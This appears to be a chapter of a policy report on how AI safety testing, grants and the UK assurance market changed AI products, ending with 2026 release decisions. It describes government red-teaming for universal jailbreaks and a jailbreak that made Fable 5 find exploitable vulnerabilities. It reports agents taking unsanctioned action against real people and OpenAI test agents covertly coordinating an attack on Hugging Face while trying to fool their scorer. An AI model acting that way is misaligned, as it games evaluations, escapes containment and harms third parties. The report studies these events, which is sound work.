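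2. The testers attack the system. They look especially for universal jailbreaks.
3. They report what they find to the developer in private.
4. The developer repairs the weakness by changing the product, retraining the classifiers that watch for dangerous material, or enforcing its rules differently.
5. The testers attack the repaired system, and the cycle starts again.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes one such cycle. The UK institute began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The two teams met about once a week. The testers sent more than a dozen detailed reports, which led to changes of all three kinds. For example, OpenAI fixed some settings that had let dangerous material through without setting off any checks.

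By the end, the testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques and after triggering many alarms. The alarms matter because OpenAI can ban a user who sets off too many. Suppose each alarm carried a 5% chance of a ban. An attacker who needed 10 alarms to develop a jailbreak would have about a 60% chance of finishing, but one who needed 100 would have less than a 1% chance. (These figures are invented, and a determined attacker could open new accounts.)

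Anthropic made a deeper change after British and American government testers found a universal jailbreak that got past its usual methods of detection. The testers had attacked several versions of its classifiers before it released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that the company restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of weakness, not just that attack.

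These are among the best-documented cases of safety money changing AI products. The testers found particular faults, and the developers then fixed them. This is close to direct proof, but it is weakened because the accounts come mainly from the companies, which benefit from looking responsible, and the institute, which benefits from looking useful.

It is less clear how much safer the public became. OpenAI also ran more than 5,000 hours of other tests on its biological safeguards, so other testers might have found some of the same faults. The government's testers had inside information that real attackers lack, and OpenAI had switched off its ban system for them, so they could find weaknesses that a criminal might never have reached.

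Safeguards have improved but remain breakable. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compared two models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first and more than seven hours in the second. In spring 2026 they broke the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and got hacking advice from it. The institute has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested.

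Some findings are useful even if the developer changes nothing, because other companies can respond by repairing their own software. In April 2026 the institute found Anthropic's Mythos far better at hacking than any model it had tested before. UK ministers reported the result in the government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders* and added that the hacking ability of frontier models was doubling every four months, down from every eight. At the new rate it would grow eightfold in a year, compared with almost threefold at the old one.

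Testing can also cause harm. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest hacking tests while it restricted internet access and added live monitoring. It was able to resume most of its testing about the end of September, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

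### Who decides on release

The developer decides when to release a model. The institute does not certify models as safe, and in 2023 the government ruled out giving it responsibility for release decisions. In July 2025 an MP asked whether ministers would give it legal powers. The minister replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*).

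The institute also depends on companies and the American government for access to models. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American officials had tested them. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the companies launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, so the lack of a British test evidently did not stop the launches.

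Anthropic had already withheld the latest version of Mythos from the institute, and reports differ on whether it explained why. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says Anthropic gave no explanation, while Reporter.gr's *ΗΠΑ* says it had at first limited the model to organisations in the United States.

Britain announced on 12 October that the institute would again see models before release. Asked how long this would last, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). More money cannot guarantee this access, and without it the institute could have twice the staff and still have nothing to test.

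The interruption could help to measure what British testing achieves. The institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release but was not due to get early access to Sol or Luna. If it now measured how long each model's safeguards withstand attacks, and Astra's lasted much longer, that would suggest that early testing helps. A small difference would prove little, because OpenAI could have reused Astra's repaired safeguards in the other two models, or American officials might have found the same faults.

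### The Alignment Project

The institute also funds research by others. It launched the Alignment Project in summer 2025, offering grants of up to £1 million, computing power and advice from its scientists. In February 2026 it awarded the first grants to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The fund had reached £27 million by then. If all of it went to those projects, they would receive an average of £450,000 each, but the institute also planned a second round.

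Not all of the £27 million is British public money. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The other backers are:

- three companies: Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services
- two British public bodies: UK Research and Innovation, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency
- two foreign ones: the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research and Australia's AI Safety Institute
- six charitable funders and investors: Schmidt Sciences, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Halcyon Futures, the Safe AI Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy

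Developers benefit from this research and may prefer some questions to others, so their money could influence what the fund supports. But OpenAI's Mia Glaese argued that the hardest problems need independent teams testing different assumptions.

### Whether grants create new research

A grant adds nothing if the scientist would have done the same work with someone else's money. Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren studied this in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (2011), using successful and unsuccessful grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health. A standard grant, worth about $1.7 million, led to only one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. They suggest that many of the unsuccessful applicants found other funding.

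The same could happen in alignment research, where an established researcher can apply to several charities, including some that back the Alignment Project. Suppose the institute followed 60 applicants who had narrowly missed a grant and found that 35 of them, an invented figure, did their projects anyway. That would suggest the grants created only about 25 of the 60 funded projects, at a cost of about £1.1 million per new project instead of £450,000. The first grants are less than a year old, so it is too early for a full comparison, but the institute could start tracking rejected applicants now.

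Funders can also use grants to move scientists to a new subject. *The Elasticity of Science* (Kyle Myers, 2020) measured how willing medical researchers were to move by examining their responses to grants reserved for particular topics. Even a small change of direction required a substantial amount of expected funding. However, the targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may have more than made up for the extra cost.

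Myers's result suggests that a fund for alignment will mostly attract people whose work is already close to it. Some may need to change little besides the description of their project. The Alignment Project seems to be trying to attract researchers from other fields too, since its advisers include theoretical computer scientists and a psychologist as well as alignment researchers. It would probably have to offer these researchers more money, but they would be less likely to do alignment research without the funding.

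Funding can also raise researchers' salaries instead of producing more research. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), the economist Austan Goolsbee found that American government spending on research significantly raised scientists' pay, because the number of scientists grows slowly. The British institute is unlikely to have this effect, as most of its staff can earn no more than £145,000 and many turned down much higher pay at AI companies. But several of its leaders came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so some of its work may replace safety work they would have done there.

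Evaluations of AI safety grants are much weaker than these studies. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), Nuño Sempere reviewed grants from a charitable fund that supports AI safety among other causes, and judged that roughly half had gone at least as well as expected. The review did not compare the grants with rejected applications, so it can't show what the money added.

### How learning from human feedback made models more useful

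Even new safety research can have mixed effects, because it may also make AI more capable. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed an influential version of it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They wanted to teach AI goals that are hard to write down. They trained a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people, about 900 times, which of two short clips looked better.

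For a language model, the method works like this:

1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. The model writes several answers to each request, and people rank them.
3. A second model, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers people prefer.
4. The first model practises writing answers that get high scores.

Developers usually build the reward model on the assumption that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the answers' scores. The chance is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A scores one point more, and 88% if A scores two points more. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the choices people made.

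OpenAI researchers led by Long Ouyang applied the method to GPT-3 in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022). The trained models gave truthful answers more often and, when asked to be respectful, produced less toxic text. They were also much more useful. People preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the largest model, this training took less than 2% of the compute OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

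OpenAI used similar training for ChatGPT, whose success in late 2022 drew money and competitors into AI. Critics therefore argue that this safety research sped up the AI race. Paul Christiano, one of the method's inventors, replied in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) that simpler methods, such as imitating good answers, would have worked nearly as well commercially. If so, the research sped up the race only slightly, because companies would soon have had useful chatbots anyway. Christiano has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it is fair to compare the research's effects with what would have happened without it. The same comparison applies to its benefits, because if imitation would have made models almost as useful, it might also have made them almost as well behaved.

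The institute's attacks on safeguards carry less of this risk, since finding a jailbreak doesn't improve a model's reasoning. They may still speed up deployment, because a company that strengthens its safeguards in response can release a model it would otherwise have held back. The British government wants people to adopt AI faster, so it would count that as a success.

### Safetywashing

Spillover also makes progress on safety hard to measure. A model might do better on a test of ethics only because it has become better at understanding questions. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren and colleagues, several of them at the non-profit Center for AI Safety, is named for the practice of presenting such general progress as progress on safety.

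For dozens of language models, researchers combined each model's results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single score for general ability. They then measured how closely results on safety tests followed that score. A correlation of 1 means that the two rank the models identically, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The correlation was about 0.8 for widely used tests of ethical knowledge and truthfulness, so a company could improve its results on those tests by building a more capable model without doing any safety research.

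In other tests, more capable models knew more that could help someone make weapons, which made them more dangerous in that respect. They were not reliably better at resisting jailbreaks or avoiding bias. Ren and colleagues concluded that safety research should concentrate on problems that general progress won't solve. By that standard, the institute was right to work on jailbreaks, but bias, which it dropped, also deserved attention.

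A safety test can still be useful when its scores correlate highly with model ability. A hospital needs truthful answers whether they come from safety research or from a larger model. The correlation also depends on which models the researchers include, and developers often improve ability and safety together, so it cannot show that one caused the other. But when the correlation is high, a rising score is poor evidence that a safety grant worked.

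In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), Ren and another group of colleagues tried to build a better test by separating honesty from knowledge. They first established what a model appeared to believe, then pressured it to say something else. Larger models knew more but were not more honest. A funder of honesty research could use a test like this to check whether models lie less, rather than pay for an improvement that larger models would have brought anyway.

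## Britain's attempt to build a market for AI assurance

The AI Security Institute concentrates on security risks from the most advanced AI and doesn't check every program that ranks job applicants or reads medical scans. The British government wants more private firms to check these programs, and has been trying to help those firms grow into an industry since at least 2021.

### The government's reasoning

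The argument in the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) has four steps:

1. Businesses and the public use less AI than they could because they don't trust it.
2. Independent assurance gives them good reasons to trust the systems that deserve it.
3. Public money, standards and a recognised profession increase the supply of good assurance.
4. Businesses then adopt more AI, and the AI they adopt is safer.

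Suppose a hospital wants software that finds tumours in scans but can't judge how accurate it is. An independent laboratory tests the software on scans from similar patients. If the software does badly, the developer has to improve it or lose the sale. Assurance can change a product this way, but only if the hospital insists on the test.

Ministers present safety as a way to increase the use of AI. In March 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament that support for assurance would give consumers confidence that services work as intended, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In June he said people need to trust AI in order to benefit from it, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium*.

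The UK government had earlier pointed to cyber security as a model for AI assurance, an industry that employed 43,000 people full-time and added nearly £4 billion to the economy in 2019. But a company that neglects cyber security may lose its own money and data, while a biased recruitment program mainly harms applicants, so the employer has less reason to pay for a check. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market* lists the benefits of checks to people who don't pay for them among the reasons the market is smaller than it could be.

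### Who is in the market

In its 2024 study, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in Britain. They employed 12,572 people and generated £1.01 billion in gross value added, the value of their output minus the goods and services used to produce it.

| Type of firm | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 225 | 43% |
| Diversified firms, which also sell other services | 182 | 35% |
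| Specialised assurance companies | 84 | 16% |
| In-house adopters, which assure AI they use themselves | 33 | 6% |

Only about one firm in six specialises in assurance. Most of these specialists are small, and together they generate £0.36 billion, a little over a third of the total. Specialists and developers employ 96% of the workforce, and the other 215 firms employ the remaining 500 or so people.

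Companies that build AI are the largest group of assurance providers, although the government's argument depends on independent checks. DSIT suggests that developers lead the market because they know how their systems work, while outsiders often can't get access to the models. But members of the public in its focus groups said they would not trust assurance that came only from a developer seeking profit.

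The counts are rough. A 2023 study found only 17 specialised companies, and DSIT treats the rise to 84 as growth, though the two studies may have used different definitions. The 2025 roadmap repeats the figure of 524 but also mentions 161 "UK-based assurance firms" without explaining the difference.

Forecasts of the market's size vary even more. In 2024 DSIT expected the market to reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if recent growth continued, which works out to about 18% a year. The roadmap gives £18.8 billion for the same year if barriers to widespread AI adoption disappear, or growth of about 30% a year.

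These forecasts partly reverse the government's argument that assurance encourages AI adoption, because DSIT expects adoption to increase demand for assurance by creating more systems to check. If so, the two would grow together even if no audit persuaded anyone to adopt AI. The forecasts also measure sales rather than safety, so a useless audit adds as much to the total as a good one at the same price.

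### What the £11 million fund has paid for

The roadmap, published in September 2025, lists four obstacles for independent assurance firms: uncertain quality, a shortage of skilled staff, poor access to information about AI systems, and too little innovation. The World Privacy Forum, a research group, found serious quality problems in 38% of the AI governance tools it examined, which mentioned, recommended or used measures that could cause harm. The government considered three ways to raise standards.

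| Approach | What it would check | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | Whether individual assurers have the right skills | Suitable training is scarce, and the limits of the profession are unclear |
| Process certification | Whether a method, such as a bias audit, meets a standard | It can be slow and costly, and best practice is still changing |
| Accreditation | Whether a firm is competent, impartial and consistent | Few relevant standards exist |

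The government chose to start with the assurance profession, and in June 2026 it launched a consortium led by BCS, the professional body for computing. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), the consortium will spend its first year writing a voluntary code of ethics, defining the skills assurers need, and identifying the information they need from clients. Biometric Update's *UK Trust Mark awarded to first five DVS providers* reported that the government has since abolished DSIT and divided its work. The consortium was still at work in December.

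The roadmap also promised an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new ways to test highly capable AI, with applications opening in spring 2026. The fund's main result so far is a Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute. NPL calls the Centre a cornerstone of the fund. The contract notice, DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), values the work at £10.5 million before tax, from April 2026 to March 2030. DSIT awarded the contract without a competition, saying there was no reasonable alternative supplier.

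ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* describes the Centre as part of the £11 million fund. If the fund pays for the whole contract, only about £500,000 remains for everything else. But the money may come from elsewhere, because Narayan listed the fund and the Centre as separate measures in March.

Assurance firms seem to have received little or nothing yet. In September, the Centre was still asking which testing problems it should tackle first (Crick, 2026, *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*). The invitation to its 10 November launch, NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, described funding and support for organisations as future opportunities. So the money appears to have gone mainly on setting up the Centre and deciding what it should do.

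The contract's published targets are modest and include at least three research outputs and three events a year. The Centre could meet them all without any developer fixing a fault or any buyer making a better decision.

### Whether distrust holds back adoption

Driverless cars are a common example of distrust slowing a technology. The Social Market Foundation's *Assuring growth* (2024) cites a survey in which 93% of Americans had concerns about them, most often about safety, and cites Forbes as judging these concerns a major reason for slow growth forecasts. But driverless cars were also expensive to develop and unavailable in most places, and the survey can't show how many more would be on the road if people trusted them.

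Small British firms gave other reasons for not getting more out of AI. Ipsos interviewed and surveyed firms involved in a government training scheme, and DSIT's *Evaluation of the Flexible AI Upskilling Fund* (2026) reports that the most common barrier was the cost of adopting AI, followed by being unsure where to find suitable tools. This evidence is limited too, because firms that want AI training have probably already decided that AI is worth using.

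About half of the employees in the Ipsos survey used AI at least once a day, but fewer than half believed they could judge the quality of its output. The British Standards Institution (BSI), which writes standards and sells certification, found that only a quarter of business leaders had a formal programme for governing AI.

Distrust probably matters more where mistakes have serious consequences. Participants in DSIT's focus groups wanted more information about assurance for high-risk uses but saw no need for it in low-risk ones. Specialised assurance firms likewise have many of their customers in finance and pharmaceuticals. An independent test might therefore persuade a hospital to buy a diagnostic tool, but it would make little difference to an office that already uses a chatbot to draft emails.

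### Whether certificates create justified trust

BSI announced three AI assessment schemes on 14 October 2026. One tests whether a finished product, such as a chatbot, gives correct and consistent answers. Another awards a certificate and a "Mark of Trust" to companies that manage a product's risks well. BSI cited a survey in which 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an outside organisation had validated them, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*.

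That survey is weak evidence that certificates increase the use of AI, because the respondents were predicting their own reactions and BSI has an interest in the answer.

Certificates can also create trust that a system doesn't deserve. Suppose 800 of 1,000 AI systems are sound and 200 are not. A strict certifier and a lax one each approve 95% of the sound systems, but the strict one approves 10% of the unsound systems and the lax one approves 80%.

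| Certifier | Sound systems approved | Unsound systems approved | Chance that an approved system is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 760 | 20 | 97% |
| Lax | 760 | 160 | 83% |

Without any certificate, a buyer who picked a system at random would have an 80% chance of getting a sound one, so the lax certificate provides almost no information. (All these figures are invented.) But if buyers can't tell the two certifiers apart, both certificates will increase sales, and the lax one will help sell 160 unsound systems.

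Something similar happened with websites. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), the economist Benjamin Edelman found that sites certified by TRUSTe, a well-known privacy certifier, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified sites. TRUSTe did little to check that sites deserved its seal, and a dishonest site has more to gain from a seal than one with a good reputation. Because Edelman only compared existing sites, the result doesn't show how many visitors the seal fooled.

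British users of AI could be fooled in the same way. Participants in DSIT's focus groups looked for shortcuts such as familiar brands, recommendations and quality marks, and did not always want to know how assurance works. A quality mark saves time, but people who rely on it won't notice if the test behind it is poor.

An experiment could separate justified from unjustified trust. Researchers would give professionals AI tools of differing accuracy, put certificates on a random half, and record how often the professionals followed each tool's advice. If certificates made people rely more on accurate and inaccurate tools alike, they would be raising trust without making it more justified.

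### When the audited company pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a developer for income has a reason to be lenient. Suppose, using invented figures, that an auditor earns £100,000 a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for three more years. If failing the developer's unsafe product creates a 40% chance of losing the contract, it costs the auditor £120,000 on average (0.4 × £300,000). If passing the product creates a 5% chance of being exposed and losing £1 million, it costs £50,000 on average. The auditor is financially better off passing the product unless the chance of exposure rises above 12%. Many auditors would be honest anyway, but developers could gradually move their business to dishonest ones.

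The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the private auditors who reported their emissions. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a different system for two years on a randomly chosen group of factories. The new system assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and rechecked some of their readings. In the second year, it also paid them more for accuracy.

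Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. Under the new one, they made far fewer false reports of compliance, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment shows that better incentives for auditors can change what the audited companies do, but not how much of the improvement came from ending direct payment, because it changed several rules at once.

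This system would be harder to copy for AI. An inspector can remeasure the smoke from a chimney and compare the result with a legal limit, whereas two AI auditors may disagree about what to measure. Repeatable tests would make lenient auditors easier to catch, which is a good argument for the Centre for AI Measurement.

The rest of the roadmap does less to make auditors independent. Professional certification would show that auditors have the right skills, but not that they are free to report problems. The code of ethics will be voluntary. Accreditation would check impartiality, but the government thinks the market isn't ready for it. The national accreditation service, UKAS, is developing accreditation for organisations that certify companies' AI management systems, but those organisations are only part of the market. The same conflict of interest could affect the external auditors that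 companies hire under the White House accord of 2026.

### Weak demand, delay and duplication

Having more and better assurance firms won't change many products if few companies hire them. In 2024 DSIT found that supply and demand for AI assurance were both below their potential. Almost all the business leaders it surveyed had heard of risk assessments, but only 35% were familiar with red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

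Frontier Economics had suggested incentives for companies to use assurance, but all four obstacles in the roadmap concern supply. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes the field as fragmented and its efforts as largely ad hoc. The government hopes better-qualified assurers will attract more customers. This is plausible if companies hold back because they can't tell good auditors from bad ones, but better qualifications won't help much if companies hold back because nobody requires an audit.

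techUK's *Growing the UK’s AI assurance market in defence and security* (2026) summarises an interview-based study by researchers at Imperial College London and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security. They found that several factors limited both the supply of assurance and the demand for it, even though mistakes in defence can be deadly. The government is the main customer for military technology, so it could create much of the missing demand itself by requiring assurance in its contracts.

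techUK, which represents technology companies, is more optimistic. It said in June 2026 that demand was "real and growing" and that what was missing was a profession able to meet it. It pointed to investors, insurers and buyers who ask for evidence that AI systems are safe. Its members include firms that sell assurance, so it has an interest in this view. The two accounts are compatible if demand is growing from a low level, mostly in regulated industries.

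In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) propose that the government create demand for AI assurance through its own purchases. The AI Security Institute would help set requirements for assurance in areas such as critical infrastructure, and UKAS would certify the firms that met them. Digital identity is an example of how a rule can make certification valuable. Under recent changes to licensing conditions, customers buying alcohol in Britain can prove their age with a digital ID only if it comes from a certified provider.

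Foreign laws can also create demand for assurance. The European Union's AI Act requires outside assessment before companies can sell some high-risk systems there. But the EU has postponed its requirements for many high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, so companies have less reason to buy assessments now.

Compulsory assurance can cause delays. The roadmap cites the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products. Certification took six months to a year on average, and many firms opted out because of the cost. An AI developer may release a new version before certification finishes, and the certificate would then describe a product that customers no longer use.

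Buyers can also duplicate work when each orders its own audit of the same product. techUK's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, published in December 2026, recommends reusing evidence to reduce cost and duplication. If ten hospitals bought the same diagnostic tool, and each audit cost £20,000 for general tests and £10,000 for tests on local patients, ten separate audits would cost £300,000. Sharing the general tests would reduce the total to £120,000.

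Buyers could not safely share every test result. Crick points out that a buyer needs to know how far a result applies to its own data, staff and ways of working. A tool that reads scans well in one hospital may do worse in another with older scanners.

### A subsidy that few firms claimed

The Flexible AI Upskilling Fund shows how public funding can fail when demand is too low. In 2024 it offered small firms in professional and business services up to half the cost of AI training. DSIT set aside £7.4 million and expected to help 2,000 firms. Only 553 applied, even after DSIT extended the deadline by six weeks. It approved 327, and 181 claimed money.

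The fund paid out £381,096, about 5% of its budget. The average claim was about £2,100, while DSIT had planned for £3,700 per firm. But most of the shortfall came from reaching only 9% of the target number of firms.

Poor design added to the fund's problems. Firms had to find their own courses, some waited a long time for a decision, and some thought the application was too much work for the money. The fund also reached many firms that were already committed to training their staff in AI, so it probably paid for some courses that would have taken place anyway. DSIT had planned to measure the fund's effect with a randomised trial but dropped the plan because too few firms applied.

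The training scheme paid buyers, so its unspent budget showed that demand was low. The assurance fund mainly pays a laboratory under a four-year contract, and the laboratory can spend all the money even if no company ever orders an audit. Spending the full budget would therefore be weak evidence that the fund had worked.

Subsidised audits might attract even fewer firms than subsidised training, because a firm expects to benefit from training its staff, whereas an audit may uncover a fault that is expensive to fix. But the assurance fund may be more likely than the training scheme to support work that would not otherwise happen. Any auditor can use a good measurement method once somebody has developed it, so no single firm has much reason to pay for the research.

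### Whether safety rises with adoption

Even if assurance makes each AI system safer, greater adoption could increase total harm. Suppose 1,000 companies use an AI tool and 2% of them, or 20, have a serious failure each year. If assurance reduces the rate to 1.5% but persuades another 1,000 companies to use the tool, 30 will have a serious failure each year. That could still be an improvement if the tool replaces people who would have made more mistakes, so the government would need to compare the AI with what it replaced.

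Any rise in AI adoption would also be hard to attribute to assurance. In June 2026, according to Computer Weekly, the government announced £200 million to help businesses adopt AI, about 18 times the size of the assurance fund. Cheaper and more capable models would increase adoption as well.

The effect on safety is easier to trace in individual products. When the AI Security Institute found weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards, both companies published accounts of the fixes. A private auditor usually reports only to its client, so outsiders can't tell whether the client fixed a fault, ignored it or hired another auditor. The government could ask assurance firms to report, without naming clients, how many faults they found and how many the developers then fixed. Those figures would be a better measure of the market's effect on AI products than its value in pounds.

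## Five development and release decisions of 2026 and what caused them

Looking only for the effects of a promise or a grant makes it easy to miss other causes. It also helps to start from a decision that changed an AI model, its release or its development, and trace what led to it.

| Decision in 2026 | What changed | Stated reason | Likely main cause | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
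| Anthropic withdraws Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (12 June) | Nobody could use either model | A US order on national security grounds | Government order | 19 days, after which Fable 5 returned with a new classifier |
| OpenAI limits the release of GPT-5.6 (26 June) | Only vetted organisations got access | The US government's request | Government request | Probably less than two months |
| OpenAI pauses training (late July) | Training of models meant for release stopped | The attack on Hugging Face, and the hacking ability of a coming model | The attack | Two weeks, but some work stayed on hold |
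| Anthropic suspends live internet access in internal evaluations (announced 9 October) | Models under test could no longer reach real websites | Unintended actions on real websites | Incidents | Unclear |
| Moonshot removes hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training (announced in late October) | The model became somewhat worse at hacking | To avoid pushing hacking ability forward with a model anyone can download | Uncertain, perhaps caution after the year's incidents | As long as nobody retrains the model |

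Neither customers nor safety funding is the most likely main cause of any of these decisions, but earlier safety work affected how several of them turned out.

### The order to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models. The order relied on export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, and covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

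An Amazon report on a jailbreak prompted the order. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, researchers had gotten Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the flaws it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that applying this standard for a recall to every developer would stop nearly all new frontier releases.

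The immediate cause is clear because the government put its demand in a letter, but its motive is less clear. Frenkel and Swanson, in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s most powerful AI models*, counted the June order as the second time the administration had targeted the company, after the Pentagon's supply-chain label in March. That earlier dispute may have made officials harsher. But they also restricted OpenAI's next release within two weeks, so the dispute was probably not the only reason.

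Testing before the launch did not stop the US government from acting against Fable 5. The government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had said openly that narrower jailbreaks would exist, and it considered the jailbreak that led the government to act a narrow one. Nobody had settled in advance which kind of jailbreak would justify a recall, so the test results could not resolve the disagreement.

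Testing mattered more in ending the ban. Anthropic trained a new classifier to detect the technique in the Amazon report. UC Today's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation then tested the old and new versions and confirmed that the new one blocked the technique. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 from 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later.

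The government kept some influence over what Anthropic does next. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes a letter in which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with officials on releases of these and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic did not keep these commitments.

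The order therefore changed a product, but perhaps only slightly. If Anthropic is right that other models could already do everything the jailbreak unlocked, blocking it prevented little harm. The agreement on future releases could matter more.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to a small number of organisations that the federal government had vetted. It said it was acting under pressure from the administration and did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Sam Altman did not object to extensive safety testing, but disliked "the government picking the customers". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, described one model in the series, GPT-5.6 Sol, as released by 26 August, so the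 restriction probably lasted less than two months.

Formally, OpenAI could have refused, because an executive order President Trump had signed in June set up voluntary testing of frontier models and ruled out "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the same section of the order created a government benchmark for deciding when a model is dangerous, which a compulsory system would need.

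OpenAI had just watched its main rival lose its two best models overnight. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) cites both cases as proof that the order had created a system of preapproval. The progressive Center for American Progress reached much the same conclusion in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which calls the framework voluntary in name only. The government reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it, so companies could not easily find out what it expected of them. In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* had already described federal policy as case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

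These interventions are hard to attribute to safety framing. The administration had come to office promising to leave AI companies alone, and it kept emphasizing speed. When it lifted the controls on Anthropic, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles said the shared priority was to get the best technology deployed "as quickly and safely as possible". In September, Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites*, 2026).

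Race framing may even have encouraged the restrictions, because officials feared that military intelligence users in China and Russia would misuse the models. RANE cited the same rivalry as a reason against the restrictions, warning that they could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models.

Limiting who could buy GPT-5.6 also did not restrict what it could do inside OpenAI. Two weeks after the limited release, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face from OpenAI's test environment.

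### OpenAI's training pause

The attack happened while OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and about 700 joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The agents seem to have been mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

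OpenAI stopped its most capable models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, and later let some of this work resume under stricter controls. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it announced these measures on 18 August. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety.

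OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the attack and to early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have a "Critical" ability to hack. OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, had committed the company to pausing development at that level.

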